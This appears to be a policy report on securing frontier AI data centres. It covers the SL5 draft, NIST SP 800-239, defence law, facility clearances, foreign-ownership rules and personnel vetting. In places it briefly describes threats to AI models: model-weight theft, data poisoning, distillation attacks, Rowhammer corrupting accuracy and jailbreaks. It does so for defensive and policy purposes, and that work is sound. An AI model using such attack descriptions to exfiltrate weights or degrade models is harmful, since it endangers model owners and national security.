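The requirements for accelerators will take the longest to meet. The draft calls for each accelerator to keep its memory closed to the host computer, encrypt what it sends to other accelerators, resist physical tampering and run only signed code. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a secure area in the server's main processor for some of these protections, whereas the draft calls for the accelerator to enforce them alone. An attacker could also leak data by combining operations that are each permitted. One possible defence is firmware that accepts only an approved sequence of operations, and another is to merge operations into larger units that someone has checked in advance. Buyers have to ask for such features before the chip design is final.

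### How much of the SL5 draft could an assessor check?

How compliance can be checked varies a lot from one requirement to the next. The encryption devices must be validated to FIPS 140-3 Level 3, an existing federal standard for cryptographic equipment that accredited laboratories already test for. An engineer with the right instruments can measure a rack's shielding. The draft also tells owners to test a sample of accelerators before accepting delivery, to confirm that the memory isolation works and that the chips reject unsigned firmware.

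The draft doesn't set a bandwidth cap, though one would be equally easy to measure. Two companies could therefore choose very different limits and both claim to comply.

Screening incoming data is the hardest case. All outside data must wait in a separate staging area while automated tools check it for content intended to corrupt a model, with people reviewing doubtful cases. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that no available tool can reliably catch a sophisticated attacker's work. An assessor could confirm that the staging area exists and that the tools run, but not that they would stop such an attack.

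The long published list of open questions includes whether private staff vetting can ever be enough, whether encryption can protect long-distance links against the strongest states, whether suitable accelerators will arrive in time, and how to isolate cooling, power and fire systems that serve several protected zones. The draft also leaves open whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. A builder needs answers to this question and the previous one before drawing a floor plan.

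In the appendix, Thiergart and colleagues also question their own accreditation rule, asking whether a company's certification of its own site gives any meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. Self-certification probably gives outsiders little assurance, since the person signing works for the company that paid for the building and wants to open it. Independent assessors would help even without a government accreditor, but version 0.1 does not create any.

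No version numbered above 0.1 appears to be public. *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (2026), apparently a working copy of the web edition, is still numbered 0.1, with an update dated 4 June 2026. Work has continued, though, and the agenda NIST (2026) published for a July workshop lists a talk by Luis Cosio of the task force on "AI705", an overlay on ICD 705 for secure work areas and protection against emanations.

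### NIST's draft for the computing environment

Guo and Tomlinson released SP 800-239 as an initial public draft on 27 July 2026 and took comments until 25 September. It is the joint work of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and CAISI. Its stated purpose is to analyse threats and gaps so that NIST can write guidelines later. It is therefore better read as groundwork than as a standard a builder could follow.

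The draft keeps the four zones of NIST's supercomputer model and adds functions to some of them. An AI gateway in the access zone filters each customer's request and passes it to a suitable server in the computing zone. The server runs the model and may draw on documents from the data storage zone or an outside database. In the management zone, a security team monitors requests and answers for signs of attack. A separate transfer point in the access zone handles bulk data moving in and out. Guo and Tomlinson's typical site is therefore open to outside users, unlike an SL5 network, though they mention that some high-security sites can limit the speed of traffic in both directions.

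Some of the threats they identify require no break-in. In a distillation attack, someone sends a model a large number of ordinary-looking questions and trains a cheaper imitation on the answers. Attackers may also send requests that take so much computation that other users can't get through. Both attacks use the access zone as intended, so the operator has to detect them from suspicious patterns of use.

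Other attacks work below the operating system. Malicious code planted in a management controller or in start-up firmware can survive a complete software reinstallation or a disk replacement. If an accelerator's memory is not properly cleared between jobs, the next customer may be able to read what remains. Researchers have also shown that Rowhammer, a technique that disturbs memory cells by repeatedly accessing their neighbours, works on graphics processors and can badly reduce a model's accuracy.

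Hardware in very large AI clusters fails daily and sometimes hourly, and defective chips occasionally produce wrong arithmetic without any error message. Guo and Tomlinson treat this mainly as a reliability problem, but such faults can also make sabotage harder to recognise. At a site that expects state attackers, a technician or intruder who damages a few machines a week could hide the damage among the normal failures.

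Shared sites have what the draft calls a three-way "trust dilemma". The customer wants to keep its data from the operator, the model's owner wants to keep its weights from both, and the operator has to protect the building's systems from code that either of them brings in. Guo and Tomlinson recommend confidential computing, which processes data in a protected area of the chip where even the operator cannot read it. Their other main recommendations are to check every user and device constantly, require human approval before critical actions, monitor the gateway closely, and design security in from the beginning.

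An assessor could do little with the recommendations in the draft of SP 800-239 as they stand. For example, the draft calls for the gateway to be "rigorously monitored and secured" but doesn't define how rigorous the monitoring must be. A buyer would therefore learn almost nothing from a supplier's claim to comply with it today. This lack of detail is reasonable at this stage, and Guo and Tomlinson themselves note that AI data centres lack established standards.

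Builders have reason to follow the NIST draft even though it is voluntary. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley Rein, points out that voluntary NIST publications have repeatedly become contract terms. Federal procurement rules and FedRAMP oblige contractors to use SP 800-53, and some purchases require NIST's supply-chain guidance, SP 800-161. Wiley Rein also observes that the new draft describes security as a duty shared by operators, customers and model owners, but most of its measures fall to the operator. If contracts keep that division, data-centre companies will bear most of the cost.

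### The parts that NIST left for later

SP 800-239 covers only computing, storage, access and management. It excludes the site perimeter, the building, the operational technology that runs power and cooling, the supply chain and the people involved in operations. The draft describes supply-chain attacks and insiders as threats to the computing environment, but leaves full coverage of those subjects to a "correlative initiative".

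SP 800-239 excludes the part of a data centre that matters to most non-traditional contractors. An electrical firm or a chiller manufacturer works almost entirely on the building and its operational technology, and the document does not specify which checks the firm's workers will face or how it must protect a pump controller.

Guo and Tomlinson give no name or date for the correlative initiative. When discussing attacks on power and cooling, they mention a "separate ongoing effort" on operational technology, which may be the same project or part of it. The most likely candidate is CAISI's AI Data Center Security Standard Framework, which Tomlinson presented at the July workshop, five days before the draft came out. Tomlinson also chaired the workshop's session on operational technology, construction and physical security, and the draft describes a security framework for the whole data centre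 as work in progress. The connection is an inference, since NIST does not state it in either document.

The two-day online workshop brought most of the drafters together. NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* (2026) describes it as part of the agency's effort to develop these standards and lists the Defense Department's supercomputing programme as co-organiser. On the first afternoon, Thiergart presented the SL5 overlay, Jair Aguirre presented an SL3 standard from RAND, and Tomlinson and Guo presented the CAISI framework and the computing analysis.

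The agenda gives only titles and speakers for the RAND and CAISI standards, which is enough to judge authorship but not the other four conditions for acceptance. CAISI has the advantage on authorship because it is part of a federal standards body. RAND has a strong technical reputation, but it cannot accredit a building for the government or require anyone to follow a standard.

RAND chose SL3, which is meant to stop criminals and insiders. A workable standard at that level could apply to many more sites than the SL5 draft, including those that cannot give up their outside connections. It could also give contractors a realistic first target. But meeting it would not show that a site could withstand the leading state-backed groups, and buyers would need to keep that in mind if RAND's version were finished first.

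### What Congress has ordered

Congress set out its main demands for AI security standards in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), which became law on 18 December 2025 and includes the intelligence authorisation act for the same fiscal year.

Section 1513 is the most likely to affect a private data centre. It requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework for the physical security and cybersecurity of AI that the department acquires. The framework must cover insider threats, training, counterfeit parts, data poisoning, tampering and theft, and must give priority to the most capable systems. Its strictest level must require protection similar to that of national security systems, the networks that handle the government's most sensitive military and intelligence work.

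The secretary must then change the department's procurement rules, or take equivalent action, to make the requirements binding on contractors. They will apply only to companies that develop, deploy, store or host covered AI under an agreement with the department. Covered AI includes the weights, source code, training data and methods behind a system that the department acquires, so the rules could apply in a company's own commercial data centre. A firm that only wires or cools the building does not fit the definition, although the AI company or site operator could pass requirements down to it by contract.

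Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework itself. The department had to give the congressional defence committees a progress update within 180 days, which Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* calculates as 16 June 2026. There appears to be no public record of whether it did so, but Congress did not require publication, so the department may have met that date.

Section 1512 concerns the department's own use of AI. It required a security policy by the same June date and a report on the results of a wider review by 31 August. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, the policy must deal with counterfeit parts, poisoned data, jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions) and unauthorised access. In early August, *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, a commentary in the *Washington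 Examiner*, said the report was still due. Again, it is not clear from public sources whether it arrived on time.

Section 6601, in the intelligence part of the act, also requires the NSA to develop and publish guidance on defending AI from theft and sabotage by hostile states. The guidance must identify weaknesses particular to advanced AI, the points in the supply chain that would help an adversary most, and ways to detect attacks and recover from them. Congress set no deadline for it. The NSA may issue the guidance in classified form, in which case companies without clearances might be unable to read advice on protecting their own models.

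An earlier proposal, the House's fiscal 2026 intelligence bill, would have brought staff vetting into the guidance. As introduced, the bill had a section headed "AI security playbook". According to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site for cleared workers, the section listed insider threats, clearance decisions and counterintelligence alongside the protection of model weights. Section 6601 as enacted mentions neither clearances nor insiders, so the NSA can still cover them but doesn't have to.

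Bills for fiscal 2027 could add more. A subcommittee draft from the House Armed Services Committee includes a Defense Department programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities and a framework for deploying AI models rapidly. Incident reporting would support the Foundation for American Innovation's call for agreed names for events such as weight theft, because people can't count or compare incidents that each company describes differently. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) reached the Senate calendar on 20 May 2026. At that point, neither proposal imposed any duties.

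### The paused programme that was supposed to help

Congress wanted the Section 1513 framework to build on existing programmes where feasible, and it named the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which the Defense Department uses to check that contractors protect sensitive unclassified information. CMMC could have supplied trained outside assessors and a procedure for turning their findings into a contract condition, both of which are missing from every draft AI standard.

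CMMC began on 10 November 2025 and is now paused in its first phase, according to the DoD's chief information officer. *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026), by the law firm McGuireWoods, uses the abbreviation for the department's newer name, the Department of War. It explains that contractors must still protect the information and assess themselves, and that the government will inspect a selected few. The suspended second phase would have made certification by outside assessors a common requirement. In September, Harper's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (2026) reported that officials were still working through contractors' comments.

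CMMC's history also suggests that an AI framework could take years to reach contracts. Crowell & Moring trace CMMC to the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2020, passed in December 2019, so it took almost six years to reach its first phase. If the AI framework took as long, its requirements would start appearing in contracts in late 2031, after the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029. Borrowing from CMMC might speed up the work, but only if the department keeps the parts worth borrowing.

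### The case against settling a standard early

Many engineers would rather wait to set standards, and they have good reason to, because the hardware keeps changing. Guo and Tomlinson report that AI companies increasingly design their own chips and store numbers in shorter formats, moving from 32 bits to 16 and increasingly to 8. Such changes can weaken a fixed rule. Halving the number of bits per weight halves the size of the file a thief must copy, so a bandwidth cap that would have made the theft take five years makes it take two and a half. A standard that specified today's connectors, rack sizes or cooling layout could be out of date before the data centre opened.

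Companies may also aim for the certificate instead of the security. A contractor with a fixed budget may spend it on documents that an assessor can check, and neglect a weakness that the standard does not mention. The Defense Department has given some weight to this complaint. McGuireWoods quotes the department as wanting CMMC assessments to focus on "tangible cyber hygiene rather than administrative overhead". Section 1513 similarly requires the secretary to weigh the security gained against how much it would slow AI development. The SL5 requirement to screen incoming data looks especially vulnerable to box-ticking, since a company could comply in full by installing the best tools available and still let a skilled attacker's data through.

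The lack of a standard also causes problems. The Foundation for American Innovation found that AI companies and data-centre operators must either treat an AI cluster like any other data centre or invent their own controls, with no consistent way to show others that those controls work. A contractor may then face different demands from each customer.

Supporters of overlays reply that a standard does not have to be permanent. Drafters can change a figure or add an entry in the overlay without changing the underlying catalogue, and users can see exactly what is new. Thiergart and colleagues plainly expect such revisions, since they numbered their draft 0.1, invited objections to individual requirements, and left many values for later. The reply is convincing for a bandwidth cap or a list of approved software, because an operator can change either without altering the building.

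It is weaker for the measures that the SL5 draft covers first, because things that are slow to build are usually also expensive to change. If a later version doubled the space that shielded racks need, or required each enclave to have its own building, owners who had followed version 0.1 would have to rebuild or ask for an exemption.

Revising a standard may not change what contractors have to do. NIST published the third revision of SP 800-171, its rules for protecting sensitive unclassified information, in May 2024. According to McGuireWoods, the Defense Department still requires its contractors to follow the second revision.

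## Getting a company approved for classified work

The rules for approving companies are much more settled than the standards for the building. They apply only when a site or contractor will handle classified information, so they don't cover a company that is just protecting its own model weights.

The rules are in Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. A facility clearance is formally called an "entity eligibility determination" in the main section, *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* (eCFR). According to *DCSA Updates Facility Security Clearance Package Submission Procedures* (McAllister, Friedman and colleagues, 2023), DCSA processes the clearances of most government contractors.

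### Finding a sponsor

A company cannot apply for its own clearance. A government agency or a cleared contractor must sponsor it. The company must also need classified information to meet a legitimate US or foreign government requirement, not just hope to win classified work some day.

A company may need a clearance to win the contract that would justify it. Part 117 partly solves this problem by allowing sponsorship at any stage where the company needs access to classified information to take part, including bidding. Employees who need classified material to prepare a bid can apply for their personal clearances at the same time. But a new company still has to find a sponsor before it has proved itself, and an agency that already has several cleared bidders may see little reason to wait for another.

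A company must limit its clearance requests to the minimum its contracts require, and the rule expressly forbids building up a "cache" of cleared employees. An electrical firm therefore cannot request clearances for forty electricians in the hope of data-centre work, and the main contractor cannot request them on the firm's behalf.

Subcontracting slows approval. A prime contractor needs a clearance at least as high as those of its subcontractors, even if only the subcontractors will see anything classified. Under a companion regulation, reproduced by CustomsMobile, the government must generally approve a company before it considers that company's subcontractors. Suppose an operator hires a builder, which hires an electrical firm, which hires a specialist in power controls. If the specialist needs one Secret drawing, the three firms above it may all need clearances first, and a delay to any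 of them holds up the specialist. It may be quicker to rewrite the drawing so that it contains nothing classified.

### Forms and managers

The company must be organised under US law, be located in the United States or its territories, and have a record of honest dealing. It gives DCSA documents on its structure and ownership, including Standard Form 328, on which it reports any foreign interests. It also names a senior management official, a facility security officer and an official in charge of its insider threat programme. All three need personal clearances, and DCSA may require other directors and senior managers to get them too.

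Deadlines are tight for a firm seeking its first clearance. *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a guide on a recruitment site's blog, says key managers' questionnaires and fingerprints are due by day 45, counting weekends and holidays. It warns readers to ignore an older DCSA handbook that allowed another 14 days for fingerprints.

Many applications fail because of errors in their paperwork. The most recent public rejection rates appear to be from early 2023, when DCSA's *Updated Sponsorship and FCL Package Submission Procedures* (2023) reported that the agency rejected 53% of sponsorship packages and that each package took an average of 1.93 submissions. JD Supra, a legal publisher, gives a 70% rejection rate and an average of 2.5 submissions for the package that the company itself submits after sponsorship. The usual causes were missing, incorrect or incomplete information. DCSA changed its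 procedures that year to reduce these failures, but it also allowed fewer attempts before removing a company from the queue, as McAllister and colleagues point out. The rates may have improved since.

Official figures for how long approval takes are mostly targets. In its June strategic plan, DCSA (2026) aims to finish vetting companies, including their foreign ownership, within 14 days of receiving the package in 90% of cases and within 30 days in the rest. Any measures needed to deal with foreign ownership should take 45 days on average. The plan gives no current average. The targets depend partly on a new computer system that DCSA expects to have fully working by the end of September 2027.

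The 14-day target almost certainly excludes the time needed to clear a manager from scratch. ClearanceJobs reports that in 2026 a Secret clearance takes an average of 59 days to investigate and 117 to decide, nearly six months in total. DCSA can grant the company an interim clearance while it completes the investigations, but is not required to. Interim access is also limited, so a manager with only an interim Secret clearance cannot, for example, see communications security material, which covers the government's encryption equipment and keys.

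Foreign founders face a harder problem because non-citizens can receive only a limited authorisation. They can get it only in rare cases, when they have unusual skills that a project urgently needs, and it never covers Top Secret or intelligence information. A foreign founder who serves only as a director may be able to stay on the board if DCSA agrees to a formal exclusion from classified information. But a founder who is also chief executive will usually have to let a cleared US citizen become the senior management official, which could mean giving up real authority over the company.

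### Space, and oversight after approval

A company with a facility clearance still needs separate approval of its safeguards before it can store classified material. An engineering firm can often do without this approval by working at its customer's premises, but a data-centre operator needs it because it is selling the space itself.

At the March meeting of NISPPAC, a committee that advises the government on industrial security, an industry representative complained that the long waits for accreditation were holding back defence production (NISPPAC, 2026). Companies have been able to approve their own open storage areas since January, using DCSA's procedures. This should help with ordinary classified rooms, but not with SCIFs.

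DCSA keeps overseeing a company after clearing it. If the company stops meeting the rules, DCSA can invalidate its clearance, which bars the company from bidding on new classified work. Existing work can continue if the customer agrees. DCSA can revoke the clearance if the company is unable or unwilling to protect classified information, and can end the clearance if the company no longer needs it. A specialist contractor that gets its managers cleared for a single data centre may lose its own clearance after finishing the job and need a new sponsor for the next one.

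### What foreign investors may have to give up

A company is under FOCI when a foreign interest has the power to influence its management in ways that could expose classified information or harm classified work. Ownership is the obvious source of this power, but loans, debts and dependence on foreign income can also create it. DCSA considers the size of the stake, whether a foreign government is behind it, the foreign country's record of spying on the United States, and the sensitivity of the information involved.

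If the problem isn't ownership, the company may be able to fix it by changing a loan, finding other customers or separating its classified business from the rest. For ownership, the FOCI rules in eCFR describe five main arrangements:

| Arrangement | When it may be enough | What the foreign investor keeps | What it costs the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The investor has no right to a board seat and too few votes to elect a director | Its shares and votes | The board certifies every year that the investor has no access to classified information |
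| Security control agreement | The investor has a right to a seat but does not control the company | Its seat and votes | At least one outside director, a security committee and yearly government reviews |
| Special security agreement | The investor effectively owns or controls the company | A minority of board seats and a direct voice in the business | The same oversight, plus possible extra approval for the most sensitive information |
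| Proxy agreement | The investor owns or controls the company and DCSA wants it kept at a distance | Legal title and financial benefits, but not its votes | Government-approved US citizens vote the shares and run the company independently |
| Voting trust | As for a proxy agreement | Financial benefits only; trustees hold legal title | As for a proxy agreement |

Under the last two arrangements, the foreign owner may still have to approve a few major decisions, such as a merger or the sale of the company. The owner gives up most of its control, but the company can compete for any classified contract. A special security agreement leaves the owner with more influence but can restrict the company's work. Before a company under such an agreement can access Top Secret and certain other closely controlled information, the government must normally find that access would be consistent with the national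 interest.

According to ISOO, the office that oversees the government's classification system, DCSA makes this finding while deciding on the clearance, so the finding need not add any time. The company waits longer when another agency must agree. For example, the Director of National Intelligence must agree when the work involves the intelligence kept in SCIFs, and the NSA must agree when it involves communications security material.

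### An operator with a sovereign investor

Suppose an American data-centre operator called Tarn has seven directors. A foreign sovereign wealth fund owns 15% of the company and appoints one of them. An intelligence agency wants Tarn to run a model on Secret information in one of its halls, and agrees to sponsor the company.

On the SF 328, Tarn has to disclose the fund's 15% stake and its board seat. The seat matters more than the stake, because the rule specifically mentions a foreign government's ability to influence the appointment of even one director. Tarn also has to list its other foreign connections, which may take longer. Question 11 covers agreements with foreign persons, which for a data centre could include chiller suppliers, overseas customers and software licences. NISPPAC's industry members complained that answering it can take months of internal work on irrelevant commercial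 arrangements, and asked DCSA to narrow the question.

DCSA would probably require a security control agreement. A board resolution would not normally be enough while the fund has a right to a seat, and a special security agreement would be excessive if the fund has no real control. Tarn would have to appoint an outside director, a cleared US citizen who lives in the country and has had no previous involvement with Tarn or the fund. It would also form a security committee of cleared directors and write a plan to keep foreign staff and visitors away from anything they are not allowed to see. DCSA may require another plan to separate Tarn's communications from the fund's. The fund's director could still vote on ordinary business, such as whether to build another hall.

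The answer could change if the shareholder agreement gives the fund a veto over Tarn's budget or choice of chief executive. DCSA might then decide that the fund effectively controls the company despite its small stake, and require a special security agreement. If the agency later wanted to move Top Secret intelligence into the hall, Tarn would need the national-interest finding, and the Director of National Intelligence would have to agree. The fund could instead give up its seat and any special rights, and Tarn could ask DCSA to accept a board resolution.

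Appointing the outside director is likely to cause the longest delay. Clearing a candidate who has no clearance would take nearly six months at the average speed for Secret cases, far longer than DCSA's 45-day target for putting the whole arrangement in place. Tarn should look for someone who already has a clearance. DCSA must also approve any additional plans it requires before it treats the arrangement as final.

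The investment may need a separate review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), the Treasury-led body that examines foreign deals for security risks. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) warns data-centre developers that even minority stakes can trigger a review, and advises them to allow time for it. CFIUS and DCSA work in parallel but on different timetables, so approval from one does not mean the other has finished. Morgan Lewis' *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny* (2026) adds that finding these problems late can affect a project's financing. Tarn would do best to settle the fund's rights before signing the investment agreement, while they are still easy to change.

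FOCI could also limit Tarn's choice of tenants, because a company under FOCI generally cannot share premises with its foreign parent or an affiliate. If another business owned by the fund wanted to rent the hall next door, Tarn might have to refuse or show DCSA that the arrangement was safe.

Once cleared, Tarn would have to report significant changes, such as the fund buying more shares, within 30 days. NISPPAC's industry members want more time to gather the details and suggest that companies alert DCSA by email in the meantime.

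### Ownership checks for unclassified work

Contractors that never handle classified information may soon face some of the same checks. In May, the Defense Department proposed a rule in the Federal Register (2026) that would generally cover contracts and subcontracts worth more than $5 million. Bidders would have to submit the SF 328 and identify their beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control them. If the department found a risk that could be reduced, the winning bidder would have to agree to deal with it within 90 days of the award.

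The proposal exempts commercial products and services unless a senior official decides that a contract poses a security risk. An agency could therefore rent ordinary data-centre space without the checks, but the official could require them for a site holding sensitive systems.

The department estimates that the rule could affect 37,740 companies, 57% of them small businesses. It allows about ten minutes for a bidder to confirm that its information is current, not counting the time needed to collect the information or change the company's ownership arrangements. CODSIA (2026), a council of industry associations, supported the rule's security aims in its July comments. The comment period has closed, but the rule is not yet final. If adopted, it would send many more companies to DCSA while the agency is trying to speed up its existing work.

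### Making it easier for newcomers

Most current reforms try to solve the shortage of classified space. The Federation of American Scientists' *Shared Classified Commercial Coworking Spaces* proposed a pilot programme that would let small businesses, nontraditional defence contractors and universities share accredited rooms, and included draft legislation. Congress ordered such a pilot in Section 874 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, as GovWin's *Small Business Sections in the FY 2025 National Defense Authorization Act* explains. The Department of Defense then asked companies for ideas through Washington Headquarters Services' *Request for Information (RFI) Commercial Solutions for Shared Classified Commercial Infrastructure*, with responses due in March 2025.

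Under the model now called Classified Infrastructure as a Service, a provider builds and runs the secure space and systems, and other contractors use them. At the March NISPPAC meeting, DCSA announced a computing setup for these sites that stores no data on the premises and connects to several networks under one authorisation.

The Department of War has also announced a Secure Space Network of mobile SCIFs, which it can place at military bases and business-support centres. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, notes that companies using them must still get a facility clearance. Shared SCIFs therefore help a company that already has a sponsor but cannot afford its own. A cooling manufacturer working on an AI data centre could use one to read classified threat reports or work on sensitive drawings, but a shared SCIF could not replace the data hall.

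Other changes deal with the clearance itself. DCSA is drafting a handbook for new entrants so that fewer sponsorship packages are rejected. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, plans to test a type of contract that would speed up clearances for startups. *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the unit was about to invite proposals.

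There is little evidence yet that any of this works. There appears to be no public count of newcomers that have won or completed classified work through the shared sites, and the mobile network and the new contract are only months old. At the NISPPAC meeting, a Defense Department official who supports the approach predicted that shared classified services would resolve up to 70% of the issues behind the more than 170 recommendations in MITRE's *2025 FAST Study Report* (2026), a review of how security rules slow down defence purchasing. That forecast covers far more than facility clearances.

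### Should companies be able to sponsor themselves?

The sponsorship requirement is a newcomer's first obstacle, but there are good security reasons to keep it. It limits classified access to companies that the government has a reason to use. Each additional cleared company gives foreign spies another target and DCSA another company to oversee. If companies could apply without a sponsor, a foreign intelligence service could set up a respectable-looking American firm and put it forward repeatedly, learning each time what the reviewers notice. DCSA would also have to spend time on companies that might never do classified work, leaving less for those with contracts waiting.

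Sponsorship is a weak test of trustworthiness, though. A sponsor confirms that a company is needed, while DCSA's checks on its owners and managers might expose a front company. The government could make sponsorship easier to obtain without relaxing those checks, provided DCSA had enough staff to carry them out. Agencies can already sponsor companies during bidding, and they could start by doing so for promising builders and equipment makers for AI data centres. This would help newcomers without clearing companies that nobody plans to hire, but agencies would have to identify the firms they need well before construction starts.

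## Getting individual workers cleared

A facility clearance lets a company take on classified work, but each employee who will see classified information also needs a personnel clearance. Suppose Tarn, the data-centre operator in the earlier example, offers Lin a job as a cooling technician in the hall that will run a model on Secret information. Lin grew up in China and is now a US citizen. She has a brother in Shenzhen, owns a flat there with him, and used cannabis until last year in a state that allows it. She has no connection with any intelligence service, and the clearance process has to distinguish her from an applicant who has one.

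*The Personnel Vetting Process* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues), a guide RAND wrote for the US government, describes up to six steps, from a conditional job offer to automated checks that continue after the decision. Lin cannot start the process herself because Tarn or an agency has to sponsor her.

### The job, the form and the first checks

Before it considers candidates, an agency grades the job by the damage its holder could do. According to the government fact sheet *Personnel Vetting Basics*, abuse of a "noncritical-sensitive" position could cause significant or serious damage to national security, abuse of a "critical-sensitive" position could cause exceptionally grave damage, and abuse of a "special-sensitive" position could cause inestimable damage. Secret work normally needs a moderate investigation, and Top Secret work needs the most thorough one.

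A mistake in grading Lin's job weakens every later check. An agency that considers only the documents she will see may choose the moderate investigation, even though someone who controls the coolant pumps could shut down the whole hall. The government can treat a position as sensitive whether or not the holder sees classified information, so an agency worried about sabotage could justify a deeper investigation of the people who run its power and cooling.

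Lin then gives her fingerprints and completes a long questionnaire about where she has lived and worked, her foreign travel and her close associates. She has to list her brother. She also has to report the cannabis, because federal law still prohibits it.

A spy can lie on the form, but an investigator can then check the false answer. Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frequently Asked Questions and Common Misperceptions* that concealing drug use can raise more serious concerns than the use itself. The form probably does more to protect honest people from pressure than to catch spies, because a blackmailer has less to threaten them with once the government knows about a debt or an affair.

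The sponsoring agency next checks Lin's identity, citizenship and credit, and searches federal financial and law-enforcement databases. If nothing serious turns up, she may receive an interim clearance, or a preliminary determination that lets her start work. Without an interim clearance, she could do only unclassified tasks. About 80% of people in vetting can start work before the final decision, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform across the government. Only about half of agencies supplied the latest data.

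Database checks are good at finding what somebody has already recorded. MacGlashing's *Closing Insider Threat Gaps*, a sponsored article by a security software vendor, describes how the government contractor Opexus hired twin brothers as engineers despite a decade-old federal conviction for wire fraud and hacking the State Department. The conviction surfaced only when one of them applied for another role that required a check. During the meeting where Opexus fired them, one brother used his still-active access to delete dozens of federal databases. An ordinary criminal records check should have found the conviction, but it would find nothing on someone a foreign intelligence service had picked for their clean record.

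### The investigation and the decision

An investigator now checks Lin's answers, collects records and may interview her and people who know her. The best leads are contradictions, such as a trip missing from the form or spending her wages couldn't cover. These checks could expose a false identity, but a recruited agent with a genuine life story, unsuspecting friends and no visible extra money would be much harder to detect.

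Most clearances involve no polygraph, but some intelligence agencies require one. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Intelligence Community security clearance process* tells applicants that polygraph questions may cover espionage and sabotage. These agencies take nine to twelve months on average to vet a prospective employee, and an existing clearance may not shorten the process.

An adjudicator who took no part in the investigation decides whether Lin is eligible. The government's 13 adjudicative guidelines cover allegiance, foreign influence, foreign preference, money, drugs, alcohol, criminal conduct and the handling of protected information, among other subjects. Very few facts disqualify an applicant automatically. The adjudicator considers how serious and how recent a problem was, how old the applicant was at the time, and whether they have changed.

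No country is blacklisted, and Lin could keep a second citizenship if she had one. The concern is that Chinese officials could threaten her brother to make her cooperate, and could also use the flat to pressure her. Current cannabis use is generally incompatible with a clearance, but Lin's use counts against her less if she has stopped, accepts that it was illegal and does not intend to start again. She could well be approved, but would face more questions than a colleague with no foreign ties.

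The adjudicative guidelines work better for identifying people who could come under pressure than people who have already agreed to spy. A worker might be taking money from a foreign intelligence service, but an adjudicator works from the investigator's file and cannot weigh a secret payment that nobody found.

A favourable decision makes Lin eligible for access. To get it, she also needs a post that requires the information, a signed non-disclosure agreement and any required security briefing.

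### Checks that continue after the decision

The government used to reinvestigate cleared workers every five to ten years. It has replaced this with continuous vetting, in which computers regularly check for signs of terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, crime, credit problems, entries in public records and matters specific to the agency. Workers must also report certain changes in their lives and update their questionnaire every five years.

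Continuous vetting is the step most likely to catch someone who gets into trouble after being hired. An arrest or a series of unpaid loans can trigger an alert years before the next investigation would have happened. But if an official in Shenzhen threatened Lin's brother, no US database would show it, and her security officer would probably find out only if she reported the threat.

MacGlashing uses the case of Joseph Daniel Schmidt, a former Army intelligence sergeant who pleaded guilty in 2025 to attempting to deliver military secrets to China, to argue for continuous vetting. Schmidt had passed his initial screening. But he approached the Chinese government after leaving the Army, and MacGlashing concedes that continuous vetting doesn't cover people who have already left. It also doesn't cover an electrician who learns the layout of a secure hall and then moves to an employer with no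 classified work.

Someone also has to follow up each alert. Alerts needing review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal 2023 to more than 100,000 in the third quarter of fiscal 2025, according to *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. Roughly 984,000 of the people enrolled with DCSA, about a quarter, are contractors.

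ClearanceJobs reports that industry representatives complained to DCSA that they had no reliable timetable for resolving alerts. Some people with open cases keep working in trusted positions but cannot move to a new contract. At a data centre, these delays could leave a real insider threat in place for months and prevent an innocent technician from transferring to a hall where she is needed. The representatives asked DCSA to involve the company's security officer earlier, who usually knows how to reach the employee.

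### How long a clearance takes in 2026

Published waiting times vary because they cover different people and different parts of the process. The figures below come from the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) and from two reports of DCSA's contractor figures, the earlier of which is ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026).

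| What the figure covers | Secret | Top Secret | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor staff, whole process, average of all cases, latest figures | 197 days | 243 days | ClearanceJobs |
| Contractor staff, whole process, fastest 90%, October to December 2025 | 156 days | 227 days | ClearanceJobs |
| All agencies, whole process, fastest 90%, January to March 2026 | 85 days | 148 days | Performance Accountability Council |
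| DCSA investigation only, all cases, April to June 2026 | 57 days | 82 days | Performance Accountability Council |
| Government target for the whole process | 40 days | 75 days | Performance Accountability Council |

A data-centre contractor should plan around the times in the first row, about six and a half months for Secret and eight for Top Secret. DCSA switched from counting the fastest 90% of cases to counting all of them, so the first two rows do not show that clearances got slower over the winter. On average, a Top Secret investigation takes 97 days and the decision takes another 126, so quicker investigations alone would still leave most of the wait.

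Comparisons with earlier years are risky. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) found that more than 60% of the official clearance statistics it examined for one quarter of 2024 were inaccurate or incomplete. When DCSA averaged the fastest 90% of cases, it removed the slowest cases overall and then the slowest in each phase, which made the process look faster than it was from 2020 to 2024. DCSA has since corrected the method. The official count also left out the time applicants spent filling in and correcting their forms, which could add up to 15 days. A new measure due in fiscal 2026 is supposed to include that time.

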